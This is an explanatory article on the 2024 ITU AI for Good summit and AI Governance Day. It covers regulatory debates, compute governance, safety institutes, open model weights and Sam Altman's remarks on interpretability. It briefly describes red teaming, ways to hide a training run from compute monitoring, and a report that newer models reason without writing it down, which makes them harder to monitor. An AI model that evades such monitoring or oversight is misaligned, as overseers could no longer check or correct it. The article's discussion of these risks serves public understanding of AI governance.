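# The 2024 AI for Good Global Summit and the first AI Governance Day

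## How the summit and AI Governance Day were organised

The AI for Good Global Summit is a conference on artificial intelligence (AI) that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations (UN) agency, holds in Geneva. The 2024 edition took place on 30 and 31 May. On 29 May, the ITU hosted the first AI Governance Day, a meeting on how governments should regulate AI and keep it safe. Ministers, regulators, researchers, company executives and campaigners attended. Neither event could make law, and governments did not negotiate a joint declaration at either one. The meetings are a useful record of what these groups wanted from AI regulation in the spring of 2024, before the UN built its own institutions for the subject over the next two years.

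The ITU was founded in 1865 and works mostly on telecommunications. It coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits across borders and publishes technical standards, which are agreed specifications or test methods. These standards are usually voluntary, but laws and contracts can refer to them. When it announced the 2024 events, the ITU reported having 193 member states and over 1,000 other members, including companies and universities (ITU, 2024). Companies therefore take part directly in its work, which is unusual in the UN system.

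### Why a summit about applications added a day on governance

The ITU started AI for Good in 2017 to find practical uses of AI that would help meet the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that UN member states set for 2030. The 2024 summit kept to that purpose. According to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024), one exhibitor showed an AI-powered exoskeleton that had allowed a paraplegic tennis player to walk again after 16 years. Another demonstrated a headband that turned the muscle signals of a man with locked-in syndrome into speech. Start-ups competed for a prize, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an interview by video link. Industry sponsors paid for most of the programme, according to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2024), a paper for the council of member states that oversees the agency.

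Governance was added to the agenda gradually. At the 2023 summit, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's Secretary-General, had called for "guardrails" on AI. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and moderated the 2024 governance day, took up that call before the event. In *AI Governance*, Trager (2024) described the task as moving from principles to practice. By then, governments and companies had endorsed many principles, but most were too abstract for a regulator to apply. Meanwhile, China, the United States and the European Union had begun to write specific rules.

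The ITU also had a diplomatic reason, telling its council that the day would include people whom other AI governance processes often left out, such as officials from developing countries and civil society groups. Bogdan-Martin told the participants that even the best ethical guidelines would be incomplete until somebody translated them into technical standards. The ITU makes such standards and already had more than 200 on AI published or in preparation, so it also had an institutional reason to take this view.

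Governments reached three other agreements in the ten weeks before the meeting. On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265 (A/78/L.49 in draft), which urged states to develop rules for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and to help poorer countries keep up. On 17 May the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A few days later governments at the AI summit in Seoul, the successor to a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, issued a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusion.

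### How many people came

The ITU reported that more than 5,000 people from 147 countries attended in person, with over 700 speakers across the three days. A consultancy put attendance at over 10,000, but the ITU's figure is better sourced because the agency ran the registration. Even that figure is surprising, because the ITU had expected 2,500 participants in Geneva. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2024) gives in-person attendance of 499 in 2017, 716 in 2018, 2,300 in 2019 and 2,500 in 2023, when the conference centre reached its physical limit. Attendance could have doubled in the same building over three days, with people coming and going, but the ITU did not explain how it counted.

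A figure above 10,000 is harder to reconcile with the size of the venue. It may include people who followed online or came for the WSIS+20 Forum, a UN meeting on digital development that the ITU held in Geneva the same week. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) gives a combined figure of over 11,000 participants for the 2025 summit and that year's WSIS event.

### The closed morning

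AI Governance Day had two halves with different rules. The morning session, from nine until one, was for about 200 people, including ministers. Participants had either been invited or bought a "Leaders Pass". According to the ITU's *AI Governance Day* (2024), the official report on the meeting, they received briefing notes about two weeks ahead. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal the speaker's identity or affiliation.

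After a welcome and an opinion poll, seven panellists discussed how to put principles into effect. They included ministers or officials from Guinea, South Korea and the United Kingdom, Lane Dilg of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The co-chair of the UN Advisory Body, the expert group that the UN Secretary-General had set up in October 2023, reported by video from Singapore. Participants then split up among 20 tables of ten. The ITU drew up the seating plan to balance geography and gender, and it mixed ministers and regulators with UN staff, company representatives, academics and civil society. Each table also had an expert adviser and a note-taker, and took one of three themes:

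- **What rules exist, and how will they change?** The briefing notes suggested that AI in warfare and the flow of data across borders might need international rules, while national law could deal with uses in hospitals, banks or courts.
- **How can governments implement the rules?** Here the notes drew attention to a gap in the technology. A law may demand that a model be fair, or that a developer report a large training run, when inspectors have no reliable way to measure the fairness or to verify the report.
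- **How can governments ensure inclusion and trust?** The notes started from the 2.6 billion people without internet access, and from the many countries that AI affects but that have no part in setting policy for it.

Participants wrote down ideas they found useful or new on cards. The ITU received about 150 cards, fewer than one per person, and compiled them into long lists of recommendations in its report. The lists show the range of ideas in the room, including a tax on computing power and an international AI governance agency, but they are much weaker evidence of agreement because nobody voted on the proposals. Under the Chatham House Rule, readers also cannot tell whether a minister, a company or a student proposed the agency, or whether anyone else at the table liked the idea. Emma Theofelus, Namibia's minister of information and communication technology, said when she reported back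 that afternoon that countries could build on existing institutions and did not necessarily need new ones.

The poll was an attempt to measure opinion more directly. Participants rated ten statements, five about AI in general and five about its governance, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They answered at the start of the morning and again at the end, and the programme included the question "Did opinions change?" The ITU published the answers as pairs of before-and-after charts. The accompanying text includes no averages, number of respondents or comment on whether opinion changed. In the captions, the scale starts at 1 for the statements on AI but at 0 for those on governance.

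With full figures, a poll like this could show how much the people in the room disagreed and whether their average answer shifted over four hours, but not why. There was no comparison group that skipped the discussion, some people may have answered only once, and changes of mind in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. The 200 people had accepted an invitation or paid for a pass, and they do not represent governments, let alone the public. The ITU has since been modest about the method. Its report *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) presents a similar poll of about 100 lunch guests under the heading "informal", as an attempt to capture their mood.

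### The public afternoon and the panel on existing rules

From two o'clock the meeting was open to the public and streamed online. Ministers from Namibia, Colombia and Bangladesh had twenty minutes to summarise the morning. Panels followed on existing rules, the work of UN agencies, the choices facing governments, AI safety (for half an hour), whether companies should publish their models, and technical standards.

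Six officials shared a 45-minute panel on existing rules, and each presented a different kind of instrument. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI, compared AI to engines. He argued that governments regulate drivers, roads and the effects on other people rather than "the engine" as such, and that the new convention likewise applies existing human rights to the settings where AI is used. Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission presented the EU's AI Act, which he called the first comprehensive and legally binding regulation of its kind. Under the act, high-risk systems must pass a compliance check before they go on sale, and regulators supervise them afterwards.

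Alan Davidson of the US Department of Commerce said the United States had started with voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. The government followed these with President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and a national AI safety institute, which tests advanced systems and studies their risks. Shan Zhongde, China's vice minister of industry and information technology, said his government was sorting AI products by sector, such as finance, health and transport, and setting specific standards for each.

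Hiroshi Yoshida of Japan spoke about the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 had agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. He wanted national frameworks to be "interoperable", which he said did not oblige every country to take the same action. Dohyun Kang, South Korea's vice minister of science, reported on the Seoul summit his country had just hosted and highlighted its declaration's emphasis on testing and measuring safety.

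The ITU recorded agreement among the six on the need for international cooperation, transparency and accountability. Agreement on such general principles was easy because their instruments differed so much in what they required of companies and states. The EU act is an enforceable statute. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, a G7 code is voluntary, and a US president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one.

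That last difference soon mattered, because Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order was the main instrument that Davidson had presented. The EU act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is still law in late 2026, and its obligations are taking effect in stages. China's binding measures on algorithms and generative AI, from 2022 and 2023, also still apply. The Council of Europe opened its convention for signature in September 2024. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul declaration remain in place as voluntary texts.

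### The survey behind the 85% figure

Most countries had nobody on that panel, and many had no AI rules to present. Bogdan-Martin said in both of her speeches that 85% of the member states that responded to an ITU survey had no AI regulations or policies. This became the most quoted statistic of the event. The ITU later repeated it in the summit's snapshot report as "85% of member states", omitting that the figure applied only to states that responded, next to a statement that the survey had covered all 193 member states.

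The two versions differ widely. The ITU's letter of 21 September 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey* (2023), invited every member state to take part. By 6 May 2024, three weeks before the governance day, 69 had replied, 12 of them developed countries and 57 developing. The ITU's council paper does not contain the 85% figure, so linking that figure to these 69 replies is an inference. The snapshot report also dates the survey to early 2024, which does not match the letter. But 69 is the only count of responses that the ITU gave at the time. If it is the right base, about 59 states said they had no AI rules and about ten said they had some.

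The other 124 states did not answer. The true share of states without AI rules could therefore have been anywhere from 31%, if all of those 124 had rules, to 95%, if none did. The survey alone cannot narrow that range, because the states that replied were not a random sample. A government with nothing to report might well ignore the letter. On the other hand, the wealthy countries that had done most to regulate AI made up only a small part of the replies.

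It is also unclear what counted as a rule. Bogdan-Martin spoke of "regulations or policies", but in her foreword to the governance report she mentioned only regulations. The difference matters because many countries had a national AI strategy but no AI law. The ITU listed 14 examples of national initiatives as of May 2024, from Brazil to Rwanda, and most were strategies, policies or guidelines. The figure is good evidence that dozens of governments, most of them in developing countries, had not yet begun to regulate AI, but it does not establish that 85% of the world's countries were in that position.

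In November 2025 the ITU sent its members a follow-up survey, *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey 2025* (2025), which should eventually provide a newer figure to replace this one. The questions covered computing infrastructure and training needs as well as policy, and members had until 10 January 2026 to reply. At the end of March 2026 the ITU was still analysing the results.

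## What speakers at AI Governance Day disagreed about

Speakers advising governments that had not yet written AI rules disagreed about what a law should require, how it could be enforced and who should enforce it. They also disagreed about whether companies should publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run or modify a model. Most of the arguments below come from the afternoon, which was public, when speakers had a few minutes each and seldom answered one another directly.

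### Must developers show that a model is safe before releasing it?

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted governments to treat AI like other dangerous products and require developers to show that a system is safe before they can sell it. Manufacturers need an airworthiness certificate before they can sell an aircraft, and drug companies must complete clinical trials before they can sell a medicine. Russell pointed out that medicines used to be unsafe. The ITU's notes on the morning panel, where he also spoke, record the same principle, that the burden of proof should rest on developers.

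His other example was nuclear power. He said engineers had put great effort into reactor safety, but the Chernobyl accident still happened and "ended up wiping out the global nuclear industry". That overstates the damage, since reactors still supply about 9% of the world's electricity, but Italy, for example, closed all its reactors after a referendum the following year. The example was a warning to companies as well as governments, because a bad enough accident at one careless firm could ruin the careful ones too. Computer Weekly reported that Russell also made the comparison at the ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore, where he said that waiting for a major AI disaster would be a serious mistake.

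Russell conceded that current models are hard to certify because they are opaque. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a wing will bear and then test the wing against the calculation. Nobody can do the equivalent for a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of parameters that no person chose. He was blunter in Paris that July, where he ended by saying, "I don't know how you stop these things from misbehaving," as quoted by Chambers (2024) in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a post to a mailing list on system safety.

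Under Russell's rule, a company that cannot show its model is safe may not sell it. If applied strictly in 2024, the rule would probably have kept every leading chatbot off the market. Hakim Hacid of the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, asked for patience and said that a safe system has to match human values, which people struggle to define. A certifier would therefore lack an agreed standard as well as a reliable test.

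India had briefly tried a form of prior approval. On 1 March 2024 its IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering the public unreliable or under-tested models, but dropped the demand two weeks later after start-ups protested. Trager, the day's moderator, asked Niraj Verma of India's telecommunications department about press reports of such a policy. Verma said he was not aware of it, according to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *The Government's AI dilemma* (2024). The episode is a poor test of Russell's idea because the ministry never specified what a model had to do to pass.

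Russell's research aims to make AI systems safer by design. In an "assistance game", a person and a machine both succeed to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied, but only the person knows them. The machine has to learn them from what the person does, so it has a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction. Russell prefers this to giving the machine a fixed objective, because he thinks people cannot specify one completely and correctly. He considers training a model to imitate people even worse.

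He was "cautiously optimistic", but felt that researchers were in "a race that we shouldn't have to be in" to learn to control AI before somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most mental tasks. He wanted companies to do much more of the safety research because universities and governments had far less money for it.

Rumman Chowdhury started with how a model is used. She was a US science envoy and ran Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises outside tests of AI systems. She told organisations to think through each application, base decisions on evidence and use existing risk-management guides, such as the one from the US standards agency, NIST. The same model can draft advertisements or advise patients, and these uses call for different safeguards. She said some of these safeguards are institutional and regulatory and lie outside the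 model.

An organisation can begin this work before it understands what happens inside the model, but it needs outsiders to look for faults. Chowdhury recommended bias bounties, which reward people for finding discriminatory behaviour, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. She called red teaming "an inexact science", because nobody knew how many testers were enough or when they had finished.

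It is hard to know when to stop testing. If testers try 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% (three divided by the number of trials). A service that answers ten million prompts a day could still fail 30,000 times daily. This limit also doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers do not choose their prompts at random.

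Russell's comparison with medicines supports Chowdhury's position more than his own. Regulators have approved drugs that nobody fully understood, such as lithium, because trials showed that the benefits outweighed the harms. A lack of understanding of how an AI system works therefore need not rule out approving it before sale. But a drug trial has a fixed dose, a defined group of patients and an agreed measure of success, and a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalents. The better benchmarks Chowdhury called for would in effect provide some.

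Lane Dilg, OpenAI's head of strategic partnerships, disagreed that safety and progress compete, saying OpenAI considered them "inextricably intertwined". She said the company released its models in stages to learn from their use, a policy Sam Altman defended the next day. She cited OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, its adoption of a standard for recording where an image came from, and six security measures it had published. She also mentioned a new Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had announced the day before with Altman as a member.

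These were real precautions, but OpenAI had chosen them itself and could drop any of them. Even if Dilg and Russell had agreed on every test, they could still have disagreed about who should read the results and decide on the release. Russell wanted an outside authority to do this, as one does for aircraft.

### Can anyone check that developers obey the rules?

An outside authority would need a way to tell who was complying. The ITU's briefing notes described an "AI governance paradox" in which law lags behind technology, but the tools for checking compliance also lag behind the law. For example, users cannot easily find out whether a developer trained a model on their data, and nobody can reliably recognise AI-generated content that carries no watermark.

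A duty to report large training runs shows the problem. President Biden's executive order, then in force, required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Suppose a company uses Nvidia's H100 chips and gets about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each, roughly 40% of the theoretical maximum. A run at the threshold would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips working for a little over three months. An honest company can do this sum and file its report, but an inspector who suspects a company of hiding a run has to find the chips, establish who used them and for how long, and show that they were training a model.

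Some researchers favour compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres needed to train and run it. They favour it because chips are much easier to find and count than data or algorithms. Thirty thousand chips fill a specialised building, draw tens of megawatts of power and come from very few suppliers, but anyone can copy a dataset to another disk, and a valuable algorithm may be a few pages of code.

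The notes proposed using cloud companies, which rent out chips, as intermediaries between governments and developers. Lennart Heim and several colleagues, including Trager, had set out four roles for them in a paper that March. Cloud companies would secure models and infrastructure against theft and attack, keep records that regulators could consult, verify what customers were doing, and enforce the rules against customers who broke them. In the example, the cloud company would notice that one customer had rented 30,000 chips for three months, and a regulator could then ask why no report had arrived.

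A determined customer could still avoid detection by spreading the run across ten cloud companies. This would slow the run, but each company would see only a tenth of the operations, well below the threshold, and a regulator would have to pool their records to notice. A large rental also may not be for training, because most AI chips run finished models. A cloud company that respects its customers' confidentiality may be unable to tell a secret training run from a popular chatbot.

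The ITU's examples of computing providers included Google, Meta and ByteDance, which train models on their own chips and would be reporting on themselves. Customers could also move to countries with weaker supervision. According to the notes, the method does little about small models, which people can train and run on ordinary hardware. As algorithms improve, small models gain more of the capabilities that worry regulators.

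The notes also suggested that a government could show other states that it had used "approximately all" of its AI chips in line with its commitments, leaving too few for a secret project. Privacy-preserving techniques could keep the details confidential. The share left unaccounted for has to be very small, though. A country with a million H100s that accounted for 98% of them would have 20,000 left over, enough to complete the run in the example in about five months.

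Participants proposed common reporting standards and real-time monitoring by cloud companies. One question in the notes was whether there were any real-world examples of effective compute governance, but the ITU's summary of the discussion contains none.

As of late 2026, regulators can demand reports and outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre, but it remains hard to prove what the chips inside are computing. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that do not. The Commission still depends largely on the developers' own figures.

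It is now practical to estimate a data centre's computing capacity from outside. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Methods for checking how the chips are used are less developed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND, who had advised the ITU on its notes, and colleagues thought that states could eventually check one another's compliance through security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers, but much of the technology had yet to be built or tested under pressure.

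### Are new institutions needed?

Inspection takes staff and money, and participants disagreed about whether to create new bodies for it. The international agency discussed at the morning tables would have an advisory board of experts and citizens. Participants also suggested a safety institute with enforcement powers. According to the ITU's summary, some of the reasons for these proposals were that global coordination would stop large technology companies from setting the standards themselves, and that strong institutions would reduce the overlap between regional and national efforts.

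Theofelus, the Namibian minister, also worried about overlap but drew the opposite conclusion. Her government kept receiving frameworks from regional, continental and global organisations, each presenting its own as the one to follow. She wanted a single set of principles that most countries could accept and then adapt at their own pace. Another agency would help with that only if the existing organisations gave way to it.

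Trager then asked her panel about AI safety institutes, which an earlier speaker had urged every country to set up. Theofelus objected to the name, because "safety" implied that AI was primarily a threat, and suggested "AI Institute" instead. Her stronger, practical objection was that a country of three million people did "not have the luxury of having an institution for everything", according to Digital Watch's transcript. Namibia had already placed its cybersecurity work inside an existing institution and was considering the same for data protection.

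The institutes of the time support her point about cost. The ITU named Britain, the United States, Singapore, Canada and Japan, all of them rich, as examples of countries that had set up or planned an institute or a similar scheme. The British government had put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its institute.

Brookings (2025), a US think tank, criticised the use of the word "safety" for a different reason from Theofelus, who complained that it made AI sound dangerous. Introducing a project on AI safety and the "global majority", Brookings argued that discussions of safety often favour Western perspectives and technical risks over wider social harms.

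Verma welcomed the institutes. He said India was a big country with many start-ups, and an institute could give them guidelines and safeguards while the government learned which direction to take. His argument, like hers, depended on scale. One institute could serve thousands of Indian companies, while Namibia would have to pay for similar expertise with far fewer developers to supervise. The third panellist, Mercedes Aramendia of Uruguay's communications regulator, responded by discussing international standards, which a small country can adopt without running its own laboratory.

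India announced its institute in January 2025, but designed it as a network of universities and other existing research bodies, close to what Theofelus had recommended. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) covers a panel a year later where the British institute's director, Adam Beaumont, discussed the latest international scientific report on AI safety. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

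Both governments dropped the word "safety", which Theofelus disliked, though "security" does little to make AI sound less threatening. The institutes' international network, which first met in November 2024, also removed "safety" from its name at the end of 2025. The testing bodies still exist, but nobody has created the international agency that participants at some of the tables wanted.

### Should companies publish model weights?

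Publishing a model's weights makes every question above harder, because a regulator can supervise a company more easily than everyone who has downloaded its model. The ITU's notes listed the fact that publication can't be undone as one argument against it. If a published model has a dangerous flaw, the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. But openness also lets outsiders examine a model, lowers costs for poorer users and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology.

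Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, made the strongest case for openness. He said that 80% to 90% of the code in any modern computing system was open source, and that it had saved society $9 trillion, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *To share or not to share* (2024). He worried less about a theoretical AGI than about existing market power, such as Nvidia's control of the software programmers use to run its chips. He argued that open models would spread that power and let people check what they were using.

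His figures are about software, however, and model weights are harder to inspect. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading open-source code, but published weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what a model will do. Russell had described this opacity half an hour earlier. Outsiders can still run many more tests on an open model than on a closed one, so openness helps, but it offers less assurance than it does for software.

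Zemlin replied to Russell's example of aircraft by saying that air traffic control systems run on open-source software, but the airline industry carries the regulatory burden. He said AI law should likewise put the burden "downstream", on those who turn models into products. The ITU's report reversed his meaning by attaching the first word of his next sentence, "Upstream", to the end of the quotation, so he appears to want the original developers regulated. His actual argument works well when a hospital or an airline stands between the model and the public, but less well when a criminal downloads the weights, because then no regulated company is downstream.

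Melinda Claybaugh of Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, agreed with Zemlin only in part. She said that developers and users of a model should both have duties, because each can do things the other cannot. Meta kept its training data private but tested its models before release, published safety tools with them and asked users to report faults. Her examples of the benefits included a mathematics tutor built for the Korean curriculum and childcare advice for women in India. Meta would not promise to publish every future model, and might release some only to researchers at first. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

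Google's Melike Yetken Krilla also described degrees of openness, from paid access over the internet to full publication. Google tested a model before deciding how far to open it. It had published the weights of Gemma, a smaller relative of its main Gemini models, on condition that users agreed to avoid causing harm. Google can use that condition to act against a known offender, but it cannot stop someone anonymous. Krilla thought AI "too important not to regulate" but warned against overreaction. She said the Ottoman Empire had banned the printing press for 200 years and fallen behind.

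Isabella Hampton of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, called open source a means to an end. She said it had served transparency and competition well so far, but companies were spending enormous sums on new capabilities while methods for managing the risks were immature. She wanted developers to evaluate each model's capabilities and likely effects before deciding whether to open it. If a model was too risky to publish, she said, governments could pursue the same ends in other ways, such as giving independent researchers computing power and data. Her position raises again the question that divided Russell and Dilg, because somebody has to judge when a model is too risky.

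At the time, open models, whose weights are published, were clearly weaker than closed ones. Klinton Bicknell, Duolingo's head of AI, said a week later that the best models were closed and that open ones came next, according to Axios' *AI+ NY Summit 2024* (2024). The gap has since narrowed, and the best open models are now some months behind the leading closed ones.

A 2026 release bears on this dispute. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, and it published the weights on 4 November. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). Claybaugh had said that open models could have safeguards, and this safeguard does not depend on users keeping a promise. But the previous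 model had scored 33%, so Moonshot still gave the public a far more capable hacking tool than before, which it cannot withdraw.

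## Sam Altman's interview on safety and governance

On the governance day, Lane Dilg of OpenAI had defended the company's staged releases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended them at greater length on the afternoon of 30 May, in a 45-minute interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Thompson was on stage in Geneva before a full hall, and Altman appeared by video link. The fullest record is the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). The software-generated transcript contains errors, such as "Chat2BT" for ChatGPT, but its wording on interpretability and governance closely matches press reports. It is the main source for Altman's remarks on safety spending, long-term rules and the UN.

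The interview followed a difficult month for OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, had left in mid-May, and Jan Leike had followed within days. They had jointly led the "Superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. The actress Scarlett Johansson had complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers, although she had refused to take part. Thompson had a possible conflict of interest, because *The Atlantic* had struck a product and content deal with OpenAI the day before the interview, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*, a report from the Associated Press. He still asked about all these OpenAI troubles, but he often moved on after a short answer.

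### Must a developer understand a model before releasing it?

Thompson's first safety question was about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. A year earlier, Altman had said understanding this would make him much less worried about AI. Thompson gave the example of a model that should teach chemistry but not how to make a chemical weapon. Developers mostly train a model to refuse requests for weapon instructions, which leaves the knowledge in place. If they understood how the model works internally, they might be able to remove that knowledge.

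"We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied. He thought progress in interpretability would help developers verify their safety claims, and he praised recent work by a rival, Anthropic. Its researchers had found the pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a Claude model. When they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. They had shown that people could locate a concept inside a model and use it to change the model's behavior, but they had found millions of other patterns in the same model.

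Thompson then asked whether this ignorance was a reason to stop releasing stronger models. Altman said nobody understood Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but people knew Thompson could follow rules, and they could ask him to explain his thinking. He said researchers had characterised the models' behaviour extremely well. He was also surprised by how quickly developers had made the models "generally considered safe and robust".

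People can learn a lot about a system from its behaviour. A bank can test whether a model treats loan applicants fairly by giving it thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the answers. It doesn't need to know what any artificial neuron is doing. But the test covers only the kind of case the bank thought to try, and Thompson had asked about stronger models, which can do things that nobody has tested yet.

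The comparison with a brain is weaker. People can predict one another partly because they have similar minds and a lifetime of experience with other people. Altman said a few minutes later that he tried to think of AI as "an alien intelligence", and that it was a mistake to assume these systems think as people do. If he is right, good behaviour in familiar situations is less reassuring in a model than in a person.

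Altman answered directly, and his answer was not new. In an interview with Harvard Magazine (2024) the same month, he said people could understand AI systems "in important ways", but he was unsure whether they could know what every artificial neuron was doing, or whether that was the right question. The press presented the exchange as a confession. The Philippine site INQUIRER.net ran the headline *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024), and Futurism's *Sam Altman Admits That OpenAI Doesn't Actually Understand How Its AI Works* (2024) described him as "stumped".

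OpenAI's engineers know how they built and trained their models, and they can measure what the models do. But in 2024, neither they nor anyone at another company could trace why the trained parameters produced a particular answer. The headlines are right about that gap, but they wrongly suggest that OpenAI did not understand its technology in general, or understood it less than its competitors understood theirs.

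The gap remains, and two leading research groups have since stopped trying to close it completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Both decisions fit Altman's doubts about explaining every neuron.

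However, the alternative Altman offered Thompson, watching what a system does and asking it to explain itself, has become less reliable. Lindsey reports growing concern that developers will catch fewer problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Thompson's challenge is therefore stronger now than when he made it. He returned to the subject in a second interview, The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026), which began with whether understanding of AI was keeping pace with its power.

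### Can a company budget for safety separately?

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, had spoken on the same stage on the morning of the interview. He proposed that companies spend a million dollars on making their models safe for every million they spend on making them more powerful. "I don't know what that means," Altman said when Thompson asked him about the proposal.

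Altman objected that much of the work makes models both safer and more useful. If engineers train a model to stop inventing drug doses, for example, it becomes safer for patients and more useful to doctors. A company could count the cost under either heading, and so could comply with Harris's rule by relabelling work it was already doing. OpenAI (2024) had made a related point nine days earlier, writing that its safety work had always taken place across the whole company.

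Altman compared an AI model to an aircraft. Passengers want it to reach their destination and not to crash, and engineers design for both at once. He said he hoped no panel would fall off in flight and admitted that aircraft were "a bad recent example", apparently because a Boeing 737 had lost a panel that January. The comparison does not fully help his case, because Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are safe to fly. After the accident, US regulators grounded the affected planes until airlines had inspected them. Stuart Russell had used aircraft the day before to argue for this kind of outside control.

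OpenAI had also once separated the two kinds of work. In July 2023 it promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. A company can measure how much computing power a team receives. Leike wrote when he left that his team had at times struggled to get enough, and The Decoder concluded that OpenAI had apparently not kept the promise. So Altman was right that a company cannot assign all its spending to one kind of work or the other, but it can set aside resources for research on future risks and let outsiders check that it did. The one-to-one ratio is harder to defend, because nobody has shown that half is the right share, and spending does not guarantee results.

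Leike's wider complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for a long time before reaching "a breaking point". Thompson mentioned Sutskever's departure in the same question, but Sutskever had publicly said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely.

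Thompson asked Altman to convince the audience that OpenAI's systems would still be safe now that the two men had gone. Altman told them to judge OpenAI by its actions. When it released GPT-3 in 2020, he said, people had doubted that anyone could make such systems safe, and a few years later hundreds of millions were using GPT-4. He thought it would help to move the Superalignment researchers closer to the teams developing the models. His answer was a reasonable defence of GPT-4, but Leike was worried about machines smarter than people, which OpenAI had not yet built, and a weaker model's record is little evidence of whether such machines would be safe.

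### Long-term rules and a project for the UN

Thompson asked which proposed regulations would help society adapt to widespread AI and which would do harm. Altman named none, saying that governments were dealing with more immediate problems, such as elections, and that this was mostly appropriate. He said rules for a world with AGI would be premature because nobody yet knew how society and the technology would change each other. When Thompson suggested the controls on nuclear weapons as a possible model, Altman said OpenAI would make a strong recommendation if it had one.

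Altman offered a method that OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company makes a model as safe as it can, releases it, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. "Society does not work on a whiteboard in theory," he said. He thought that trying to design a new social contract all at once would go badly, and that people were much more likely to arrive at one by trial and correction.

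In 2021, a parliament writing rules for chatbots would have had to guess whether people would use them for homework, programming or companionship. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could observe how people used them. A fault also does less damage in a weak model than in a strong one, so it is better to find it early. Altman mentioned that OpenAI had recently shut down several influence operations using its tools. This is good evidence for his method of learning from released models, because laboratory tests can show how someone might misuse a model, but only real use reveals who is misusing it and how.

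The method depends on early mistakes being small enough to repair, and on the lessons from one model still holding for the next. It also suits OpenAI commercially, since the releases it learns from also bring in customers. That is a reason to want somebody else to judge when the company has learned enough, though it does not make the argument wrong. At the end of the interview, Altman told the officials in the hall not to neglect the long term. To follow this advice, they would have to think about some rules before the technology that needed them arrived.

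Thompson asked whether the UN should pursue Altman's earlier idea that billions of people might one day tell an AI system what they wanted, so that it could help governments make decisions. Altman said it would be "a great project for the UN" to discuss how to collect what he called "the alignment set of humanity". This would include how AI systems should behave by default, what limits they should observe and how far each user could change the settings.

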